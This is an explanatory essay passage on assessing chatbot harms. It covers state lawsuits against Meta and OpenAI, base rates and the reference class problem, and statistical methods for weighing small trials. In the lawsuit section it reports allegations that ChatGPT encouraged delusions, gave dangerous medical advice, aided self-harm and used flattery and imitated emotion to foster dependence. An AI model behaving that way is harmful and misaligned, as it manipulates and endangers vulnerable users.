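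The documents are more useful as evidence than the payment. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned against Meta, says the states relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages, which they obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. Researchers can evaluate such studies directly. Meta's own 2020 experiment on leaving its platforms is better evidence about causation than the size of any settlement.

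The settlement may also make a future lack of reports about harmful features better evidence that there are none. The California Attorney General says it bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and requires Meta to accept an independent auditor, who will have wide access to the company's information and can take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor does the job well, a harmful feature is less likely to go unreported.

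### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two months after Meta settled, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states' main charge, Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that the company claimed without good grounds that its products were safe. The complaints give examples in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or helped people harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent.

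OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT, including safeguards against content about self-harm and reminders to take a break. It also says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The protections could be real and still fail some users. To decide whether OpenAI deceived anyone, a court would need to know how well its staff thought the protections worked when the company described them to parents.

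The complaints that eight states filed on one day share lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation filed eight times than to eight investigations that reached the same result. Florida had sued separately in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* makes stronger allegations about the company's conduct, including that it concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

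No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give the claim about flattery some support, but they can't show that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering to keep people hooked. The company might have trained the model on users' ratings and discovered too late that users reward flattery.

Discovery could settle which of these happened. The most revealing record would be a dated internal study of distress or dependence among heavy users, which the court could compare with what OpenAI was telling parents at the time.

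## Base rates and the choice of reference class

The lawsuits against OpenAI may take years to reveal what the company knows about its heaviest users. Parents and regulators who have to judge chatbots before then can start from a base rate, which is how often earlier products turned out to be harmful.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of such records while helping to write a school curriculum. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses curriculum writing to explain two ways of forecasting. A team takes the inside view when it reasons from the details of its own project, and the outside view when it starts from the record of similar projects.

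Nobody on the team could have listed every illness and quarrel that would slow the work down, but other teams' finishing times already included such delays. A base rate of harm among new products also includes harms that nobody predicted when the products went on sale. The base rate is most useful while there are few studies of a product, because good direct evidence soon outweighs it.

### One product, many classes

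A companion app belongs to the class of new media that worried parents, but also to the classes of software sold to teenagers, products designed for frequent use, and things that doctors have compared to drugs. These classes may have very different rates of harm. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in 1866. Anything we want to predict has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked what we should advise an Englishman with tuberculosis.

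Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a similar puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid to get in. The puzzle is whether one spectator, Alfred, a Canadian and former boy scout, sneaked in without paying.

| Class that Alfred belongs to | Number who paid | Chance that he didn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 spectators | 10 | 99% |
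| The 10 former boy scouts | 9 | 10% |
| The 3 Canadians | 2 | 33% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that we should use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. By this rule, we would use the boy scouts rather than all the spectators. We can't use it to choose between the boy scouts and the Canadians, because neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only person in both. Reichenbach thought that all we could do in such cases was gather more information about the overlap.

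For Alfred, that information is already in the table. If he had sneaked in, the nine boy scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. So Alfred must have paid. Neither class shows this on its own. Records rarely allow this kind of deduction, but it is worth checking what the classes imply together before arguing about which one to use.

Reichenbach's rule also involves a trade-off, because narrower classes have fewer members. The narrowest class for a companion app is other companion apps, and we don't yet know the outcome for any of them. The class of all consumer products has millions of members, but most of them, such as umbrellas, provide no evidence about dependence.

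Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects all the main definitions of probability, not only the frequency definition, as some philosophers had thought. He treats a probability as always relative to some condition. The chance that Alfred paid has a definite value given only that he is Canadian, and also given only that he was a boy scout. So "the base rate is 30 per cent" is incomplete until the speaker says what it is the base rate of.

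Roth and Tolbert also give the example of John Hope Franklin, a black historian who belonged to a Washington club where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, but she classed him by his race, which was only correlated with the job, instead of by the uniform, which was directly connected with it. The example and Bartha's test for analogies both support choosing a class whose members share whatever the outcome depends on. If we want to know whether an app makes people dependent, "products with unpredictable rewards" is a better class than "products made by large companies".

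Roth and Tolbert mainly argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose an insurer has two equally accurate models, and for 5,000 customers one puts the risk of death within a year at 2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. After a year the insurer can count the deaths in that group, see that at least one model was wrong about it, and correct that model. Someone judging a single new product has no such group. The best substitute is to test a method of choosing reference classes on older products and see whether it would have given sensible answers.

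### The quarrel over the outside view

Professional and amateur forecasters have argued about this for at least twenty years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from 2005, one writer proposed a reference class for supposedly unprecedented events. We could collect past predictions of such events and see what share came true. Another writer replied that if no class is obvious, you can't invent one and call the result an outside view. The collection would be useful, since people often insist that their own case is special. But it would give the same starting estimate for a cure for ageing as for an alien landing, so that estimate would need a lot of adjustment.

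Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people use the phrase "outside view" to cut off debate. Someone names a class, states its record and treats any mention of details as an excuse. Yudkowsky accepts the method for tasks like Christmas shopping, where this year resembles past years about as much as they resemble each other. New technologies differ from one another far more than Christmases do, so each side can name a class that suits it.

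In the dispute over chatbots, a critic can choose the reference class "products whose makers profit from compulsive use", which brings cigarettes and slot machines to mind. A defender can choose "new media that alarmed parents", which brings novels and radio to mind. Most of each conclusion comes from the choice of class, although both people seem to be reporting history.

The crudest base-rate argument uses a reference class with one member, such as "People once worried about radio" or "People once trusted cigarettes." Either example adds almost nothing to what we know, because everyone already knows that at least one worry was groundless and at least one trusted product was harmful. A single example drawn at random from all past alarms would be slight evidence, but people pick their examples to make a point.

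David Manheim, an experienced forecaster, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that there is no single outside view, because every reference class depends on a theory about what drives the outcome. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, we could look at North Korean men of his age, at his family or at dictators of small countries. If we narrow the last group to dictators with nuclear weapons who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was later killed, Kim is the only member. Manheim advises consulting several classes.

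Readers objected that Manheim hadn't explained how to choose among the classes or how much weight to give each. He replied that weights aren't really the answer, and that a good causal model makes the choice of class less critical. When he forecast share prices, for example, he did very well by taking the odds from the options market, where traders bet on future prices, while other forecasters built models from past prices. This is good advice where a causal model exists, but we don't yet have one for dependence on chatbots, so several classes remain reasonable and it is more honest to report more than one.

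Even people who agree on a reference class can disagree about which outcome to count. Many writers put AI in the class of major technologies and point out that these have made people's lives longer and richer. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), Manheim accepts the class but looks at the transitions. He argues that the largest technological changes were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that such changes can do immense harm for generations before the benefits arrive. For someone asking what chatbots will do to today's teenagers, the transition matters more than the eventual result.

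### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Advocates of early action on chatbots can cite a study that found most supposed false alarms were not false. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting, and accepted only four as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner reached the same total in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter.

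Their definition of a false alarm has two parts. A public authority must have suspected a risk and acted against it, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must then have given at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk wasn't there. They judged each case mainly from reviews by international and national scientific bodies. The chapter lists every verdict, and the totals are these:

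| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain spruce forests |
| Unsettled | 32 | Brain tumours from long-term use of mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Autism from the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Critics looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power, where accidents and waste also matter |
| The remedy had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
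| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms have little in common. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning, but scientists later found that the mechanism doesn't seem to apply to people. US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, but reviews since the 1980s have found such food safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected a blight to ruin much of the harvest, but the blight did far less damage than the year before.

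The response to the fourth false alarm hurt people. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The government set out to vaccinate every American and reached 40 million before it stopped. The epidemic never came, but by December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. It affected between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million unvaccinated people.

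Swine flu and corn blight are diseases, so only two of the four concern a product or process that people feared. Two cases provide very little evidence of how false alarms about products arise.

The low total also depends on how a false alarm is defined. The MMR scare was groundless and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner don't count the scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense if we are asking how often regulators overreact. But the question about chatbots is closer to how often public fears are unfounded, and the MMR scare should count toward that.

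Unsettled cases don't count as false either, and safety is hard to establish. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A harmless product can therefore stay in the unsettled group for decades. The same 88 cases give very different shares of false alarms under different rules:

| Counting rule | False alarms | Share |
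|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's definition, out of all 88 | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only regulated cases judged real or false | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| The same, plus all 11 unregulated cases as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus all 32 unsettled cases as false | 47 of 75 | 63% |

The last two rows are upper limits, since some of those fears were surely justified. The unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many users serious infections.

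In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analysis expert Louis Anthony Cox (2007) praised the idea of checking how often precaution goes wrong but disputed the study's verdicts, arguing that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual harm. He objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as causes. It also took the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which could also explain why the study found so few false alarms.

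Hansen and his co-authors responded the same year, and Hansen and Tickner returned to the issue in their 2013 chapter. They accept that interpreting the evidence is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that they are confident in the main result because it rests on so many cases.

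A large number of cases reduces the effect of random mistakes, but Cox argues that the mistakes all point the same way. If half of the 28 risks listed as real were false alarms, the number of false alarms among the 32 settled cases would rise from 4 to 18, or 56 per cent. At least one verdict does look doubtful, because Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG) as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes it as generally safe. But Cox would need to show errors in about half of the 28 to overturn the finding that most of the settled cases were real, and some of them, such as asbestos and second-hand smoke, are beyond serious dispute.

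The main difficulty with using the study as a base rate is that its cases came from a search for examples that other people had called overreactions. A large share came from a few books and reports, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which starts with a 1959 scare over cranberries and includes the 1989 scare over the apple spray Alar and later ones. The study is good evidence that the people who called these cases overreactions were often wrong or premature. But it leaves out alarms that everyone accepts were justified, because nobody accused regulators of overreacting to them.

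Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. But most of the missed warnings they have in mind come from the Agency's own reports, whose editors were looking for them. We can't learn which mistake is more common by comparing the sizes of two collections assembled for different purposes.

### Radio, novels and other old worries

Sceptics can cite a different history, described in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), in which similar fears follow one new medium after another. Greek philosophers worried about writing. In the eighteenth century, critics warned of "reading addiction" and blamed novels for reckless and immoral behaviour. Similar fears followed about radio, then television, and now smartphones and social media.

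Her most striking example is the 1941 study of radio that critics of the addiction label also cite. In it, the American paediatrician Mary Preston described her observations of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and that many took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed more of the dramas were also more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

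Radio had spread quickly. According to Orben, Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, and in 1936 children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. Parents felt they couldn't keep it out of the house. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

Preston's study shows that a doctor can compare a medium to alcohol in a respectable journal and later seem badly mistaken. Her standard for addiction must have been loose if more than half of the children met it, and the questionnaires for chatbot users have a similar weakness. The link between crime drama and nervousness or poor sleep doesn't show which caused which, because anxious children may have been drawn to frightening stories. Hours of crime drama may still have affected some of these children.

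Orben's history also can't show that the worries were unfounded, because a worry can fade without anyone answering it. She writes that research is usually too slow to settle the question before a newer technology takes over the public's attention. For example, a large British study found that television didn't make children more aggressive, yet an American task force later called violence on television a major contributor to violent behaviour. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors not to play down television's effects merely because well-validated research was lacking. Television therefore belongs with Hansen and Tickner's unsettled cases rather than with saccharin.

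Orben quotes Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, who in 1935 listed films, the telephone, comic strips and the automobile among earlier inventions that had frightened parents. Cars have killed millions of people since then, which undermines the comforting version of the history. Parents in 1935 may have been thinking more of morals than of crashes, but a product can be dangerous even if some of the fears about it now look quaint.

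The examples are also few. Suppose the sceptic is right that novels, films, comics, radio and television were all harmless, and suppose they are a random sample of the media people have worried about. If 45 per cent of such worries were justified, five chosen at random would still all be groundless about 5 per cent of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). So five false alarms would not rule out that almost half of such worries are justified. And these five are not a random sample, because we remember panics that look foolish now and seldom use the word "panic" for fears that came true.

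Orben complains that psychologists start from nothing with each new technology instead of building on what they learned from the last one. She doesn't use her history to estimate how often new technologies cause harm, so people who cite the paper as proof that chatbots are harmless are relying on a conclusion she didn't draw.

### Three different rates

People arguing about alarms often confuse three rates. Invented numbers make them easier to tell apart. Suppose companies launch 200 new products, of which 10 are harmful. People raise the alarm about 8 of the harmful products and 12 of the harmless ones.

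- The share of all products that are harmful is 10 of 200, or 5 per cent.
- The share of alarms that are justified is 8 of 20, or 40 per cent.
- The share of harmful products that had an early warning is 8 of 10, or 80 per cent.

Even an accurate history of only the 12 false alarms, or only the 10 harmful products, wouldn't let a reader work out any of the three rates. Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of overreaction and Orben from recurring worries, so neither history gives the share of all new products that proved harmful.

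The second rate is the most relevant one because people have already raised the alarm about chatbots. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer than most to measuring it. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book, and used evidence from a further generation to judge which warnings had been right. He found that 18 of the 31 warnings (58 per cent) were valid.

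Mazur didn't assemble the list himself, so he couldn't fill it with cases that suited his conclusion, but it is small. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of all publicised warnings, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 74 per cent. The list also includes only controversies that Lawless thought worth recording, which leaves out alarms that faded within a week. People can also disagree about which warnings were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's table, for example, credits Mazur with calling the warning about MSG one. And RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, which announces a talk by Mazur, mentions asbestos, DDT, thalidomide, X-rays and radioactive waste, all of which, unlike a chatbot, injure the body directly.

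Mazur also found that warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't full of other health threats. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true, so the number of headlines comparing chatbots to cigarettes isn't evidence for or against harm.

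The warnings about chatbots are mixed by Mazur's signs. Some come from university trials, but many come from politicians and campaigners, and they arrived during a long argument about social media. The signs can also fail in a particular case. Rachel Carson was right that the pesticide DDT damaged wildlife, although she wrote as a journalist with some scientific training, at a time when the public was still talking about cranberries and thalidomide.

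### A rate with a proper denominator

Medicine has better figures, because regulators keep a complete list of the drugs they approve. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Nicholas Downing and his colleagues, who followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32 per cent of the medicines, or about 71, had a new safety problem serious enough for official action.

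The 222 medicines include those that nobody ever worried about. The researchers also defined a safety event in advance, so they couldn't choose drugs by how memorable their stories were. The chance of an event within ten years of approval was 30.8 per cent, with a plausible range of 25.1 to 37.5 (Healio, 2017). The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. Problems come to light this late partly because most of the main trials behind an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less (The Hospitalist).

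Even such a careful rate depends on which outcomes the study counts. The 123 events in the study were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals from the market. Someone could truthfully report that a third of new drugs turn out to have serious safety problems, or that about 1 in 70 is too dangerous to sell. Another study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, left out safety communications and estimated a 20 per cent chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years.

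The rate also varies by type of drug. Fricker, reporting on the same study for ecancer, gives 60 per cent for psychiatric drugs and 21.4 per cent for drugs that treat cancer and blood diseases. By Reichenbach's rule, a doctor assessing a new antidepressant should start from 60 per cent rather than 32, though the 60 per cent figure is based on fewer drugs.

Some apparent conflicts between rates disappear when we check the definitions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 per cent, later had a safety action. That is more than three times Downing's figure for cancer and blood drugs. The newer study also counted additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing's team didn't, so the higher rate need not reflect the faster approval. The 52 drugs had 6 new boxed warnings,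 4 safety communications and 2 withdrawals for safety. Even if these affected 12 different drugs, the share would be only 23 per cent, close to Downing's figure.

We can't apply the 32 per cent figure directly to chatbots. Medicines are chemicals and, unlike most AI products, they have passed trials that screen out many dangerous candidates. The FDA also keeps looking for problems after approval. No agency monitors apps in the same way, so an app could do as much harm as a drug and never receive an official warning.

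To get a comparable figure for software, researchers could list every app that passed ten million users between 2005 and 2015, including those now forgotten. They would specify which harms to look for in advance, then search for evidence on each app. They would probably have to class most of the apps as unsettled because nobody has studied them, and they should publish the number of unsettled cases too.

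### How to report a range

Anyone who has to give a starting figure for an AI product should first write down which harm the figure is for, since the reference classes above measure quite different things.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Rate | Main weakness for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised warnings, 1948–1971 | The warning was valid | 18 of 31 (58%) | Mostly chemicals, drugs and radiation |
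| Alleged overreactions that Hansen and Tickner judged real or false | The risk was real | 28 of 32 (88%) | Critics chose the cases, and Cox disputes the verdicts |
| New media that worried parents, from Orben | Lasting harm | No count | Known for the worry, not for the result |
| New US medicines, 2001–2010 | A later safety action | 32% | Chemicals that had already passed trials |
| The same medicines | Withdrawal from the market | 3 of 222 (1.4%) | The same, and no agency can withdraw an app in this way |

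Averaging these rates would be a mistake, because one measures how often a warning was valid and the other how often a drug left the market. The midpoint between 58 and 1.4 per cent, about 30 per cent, doesn't describe either outcome. The range should include only classes whose rates measure roughly the same outcome and whose members have the feature the harm depends on.

To estimate the probability that companion apps make some teenagers dependent, a person who sees the apps as suspected products might start from Mazur's 58 per cent. A person who sees them as a new medium has no counted rate, but we can grant that the five earlier worries were all groundless. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which turns none in five into one in seven, or 14 per cent. A fair report would then give a range of about 15 to 60 per cent, depending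 on whether we count the apps as suspected products or as new media, before considering any study of the apps themselves. This range is for whether dependence occurs at all. The probability that it is as common as among smokers must be lower, because that is a stronger claim.

It also helps to choose the reference classes before looking up their rates, and to ask someone who disagrees to add one. If the critic and the defender each name a class in advance, neither can drop it because its rate weakens their case. They may still disagree about where in the range of rates to start, but they will know that they disagree about whether a companion app is more like a suspected chemical or a radio serial.

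## How to combine an analogy, a base rate and a few studies

A critic may compare a companion app to a suspected chemical, while a defender may compare it to a radio serial. Each can express that view as a weight, the probability that the app belongs with one class of products rather than the other, and combine it with the base rates for both classes and any available studies. The calculations below illustrate the method with mostly invented numbers, so the results are not estimates of how dangerous any real app is.

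### An analogy as a weight between two classes

Suppose 60 per cent of products with unpredictable rewards make at least one in twenty regular users dependent, but only 5 per cent of ordinary entertainment products do. Both figures are illustrative and use the same measure of harm.

The defender thinks there is one chance in ten that the app belongs with the first class, and the critic thinks there are three.

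| | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the class with a 60% rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight on the class with a 5% rate | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Prior | 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% | 18% + 3.5% = 21.5% |
| After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 26% | 45% |
| After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 | 92% | 96% |

To get the prior, we multiply each class's rate by its weight and add the results. To account for a study, we convert the prior into odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back into a probability. The defender's prior of 10.5 per cent is odds of 10.5 to 89.5, or 0.117. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.352, and 0.352 divided by 1.352 is 26 per cent.

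If a study would find signs of dependence 60 per cent of the time when a product causes dependence and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't, finding those signs would have a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 20, or 3. Finding none would have a ratio of 40 divided by 80, or 0.5, and would lower the two estimates to about 6 and 12 per cent.

The choice of weights matters most while the evidence is weak. After one modest study, the critic and the defender are still 19 points apart, but after very strong evidence they nearly agree. By the mid-1950s, the studies of smoking were so strong that it hardly mattered whether cigarettes resembled any earlier poison.

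An analogy can at most move the app from one class to the other. Even someone certain that the app belonged in the first class would start with a 60 per cent probability of harm, because four in ten products in that class didn't cause it.

It is easy to count the same fact twice. Suppose the critic first gave the analogy a weight of 0.1, then raised it to 0.3 after reading a trial in which warm chatbots increased attachment, because this made the app look more like an addictive product. If she then also treats the trial as a study with a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate rises to 45 per cent. Counting the trial only once would have raised her estimate from 10.5 per cent to 21.5 per cent if she changed the weight, or to 26 per cent if she applied the likelihood ratio.

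The same mistake can happen with two studies. If two studies are independent and each has a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9, which would raise the defender's 10.5 per cent to 51 per cent. But two surveys of students might both find a link between chatbot use and depression because depressed students turn to chatbots for comfort. The second survey would then mostly repeat the first one's error, so multiplying the ratios would overstate their combined evidence.

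### Shrinking a surprising early result

The first calculation addresses whether a harm exists, but readers also need to know how large it is. The first trial of an app, with about 180 people, might find that it raises loneliness by 0.30 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.15. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a result from the truth. This result is twice its standard error, so it is barely statistically significant.

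Most of the effects in larger trials of chatbots and social media are nearer 0.1 than 0.3. We might therefore begin with a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, which means we think there is about a two-thirds chance that the true effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10. The standard way to combine the prior with the trial gives more influence to whichever is more precise:

1. The precision of the prior is 1 divided by 0.10 squared, or 100.
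2. The precision of the trial is 1 divided by 0.15 squared, or about 44.
3. The trial therefore gets 44/144 of the weight, about 31 per cent.
4. The combined estimate is 31 per cent of 0.30 plus 69 per cent of zero, or about 0.09.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The trial still counts as evidence, and there is now an 87 per cent chance that the app makes people at least slightly lonelier. But the likely effect is less than a third of the headline figure, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.26.

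The estimate depends on both the width of the prior and the precision of the trial. With a prior twice as wide, it would be 0.19. With the original prior and a trial of about 4,400 people, which would have a standard error of 0.03, it would be 0.28, because such a precise result needs little correction. The two-week trial in which people gave up AI found an effect of 0.10, and its range suggests a standard error of about 0.05. The original prior would reduce that effect only to 0.08, so this large trial with a modest result leads to nearly the same conclusion as the small trial with an alarming one.

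A prior centred on zero treats harm and benefit as equally likely, so it doesn't assume the app is harmless. It shrinks estimates of benefit just as much as estimates of harm, including those from small trials in which a chatbot improves people's mood. Someone with evidence that similar apps raise loneliness by 0.10 on average could centre the prior there, and the estimate would be 0.16. She should give the source of the 0.10, which can't be the trial she is about to add.

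### Why small published studies exaggerate

Suppose the app's true effect is 0.10 and many teams run trials of 180 people. A result has to reach 0.29 to count as a significant increase, so every trial that finds one overstates the effect by a factor of at least 2.9. Only about one trial in ten would get a significant result. If journals and newspapers mainly report those trials, readers will hear of a large harm when the real one is small, even if every researcher is honest.

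This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that a stricter significance threshold doesn't fix it and may make it worse, because only even more exaggerated results can meet the new threshold.

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the power of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of medical research. A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result given the treatment's true effect. The median was only 13 per cent. When a trial with that much power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. If we know only that a result is just significant, we should expect it to overstate the effect by a factor of about 1.7. That figure is lower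 because some just-significant results come from trials with more power.

Doctors usually recruit enough patients to detect a benefit worth having, so low power doesn't mean they planned their trials badly. Van Zwet and colleagues think the treatments often work less well than people hoped.

If we divide 0.30 by 1.7, we get 0.18, which is twice the estimate of 0.09 above but still well below 0.30. The treatments in the Cochrane trials tended to have larger effects, relative to the noise, than a prior of 0.10 allows for. To choose between the two estimates, we have to decide whether a chatbot trial is more like a trial of a medicine or a trial of giving up Instagram, which is the reference class problem again. Van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to reject the idea of treating a new trial as one more draw from the database, and they offer their method as a supplement to other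 analyses.

We learn almost nothing from a statistically significant result when a study has extremely low power. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6 per cent power. The significant results overstated the size of the effect nearly ten times on average, and one in four had the wrong sign, which would make a harmful product look beneficial or a beneficial one look harmful.

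An exaggerated result can also lead to false reassurance later. The guide describes researchers who use the inflated figure to plan the next trial and so recruit too few people. They need about 350 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. If the true effect is 0.10, a trial of that size will miss it about 85 per cent of the time, and the app's maker can then say that the harm failed to replicate. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 would require about 3,100 participants.

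*Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) cites an estimate from the Cochrane data that only about 29 per cent of exact repeats of a just-significant trial would also be significant. One failed repeat is therefore weak evidence that the first result was a fluke. Pooling the two trials is better than asking which of them was right.

### A trial in which nothing terrible happened

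Small trials exaggerate the effects they detect, and they can also miss rare, severe harms entirely. Suppose that 1,000 people use a companion app for a month and none of them has a psychotic episode or attempts suicide. If the true risk were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent. A higher risk would make that result even less likely, so 0.3 per cent is roughly the highest risk that fits the trial. A risk of that size would affect three million people among a billion users.

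This is the reasoning behind the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of participants, which Aronson calls the rule of three in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*.

| People observed, with no severe event | Highest risk that fits | The same risk among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

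Three million is an upper limit, not an estimate. A campaigner who says that the app may be harming three million people is treating the size of the trial as a finding about the app. A company that calls the app safe because nothing went wrong is making a similar mistake. If the app harmed 1 user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no cases. The clean result therefore barely distinguishes an app that could harm 100,000 people in a billion from one that harms nobody.

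We usually know more about a risk than we learn from one trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when people put it into further calculations, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose earlier research suggested a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and we give it the same weight as one case observed among 10,000 people. Adding 1,000 people without a case gives one in 11,000, or about 91,000 people in a billion. This is far below the upper limit of three million, but it is only as reliable as the earlier research.

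Before using the rule of three, we should check whether the researchers would have noticed a severe event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many people they studied and for how long, and says that a general well-being scale can't replace a proper check for harms. In a chatbot trial, a participant who has a breakdown may simply stop answering the questionnaires. If the researchers record her as a dropout without finding out why she left, they can truthfully report that they saw no severe events.

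### Deaths and breakdowns among a billion users

Chatbots have so many users that newspapers will report suicides and psychotic episodes among them whether or not chatbots play any part. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives a global suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021. At that rate, about 89,000 people in every billion die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week.

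The figure is rough. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that only 86 of 183 countries had death records good enough to use directly, and that officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of unknown cause. Chatbot users also differ from the world's population in age and wealth, so their background rate could be higher or lower.

If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among a billion users by 1 per cent, about 890 more or fewer people would die each year. We couldn't detect either change in the total number of suicides, because we don't know the background rate that precisely. In both cases a reporter could find a new death of a chatbot user every day, so we can't infer from the number of such stories whether chatbots cause suicides, prevent them or do both.

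OpenAI's figures on users in crisis cover many more people than news reports do. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares below for users active in a given week, not a given month as The Irish Times reported.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
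| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

We can't add up the rows, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of an emergency, and they may not have been seeking mental health help. Someone in a manic state, for example, may be asking for help with a business plan. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* missed this distinction when it applied the first share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and described the resulting 560,000 as people turning to it for mental health help.

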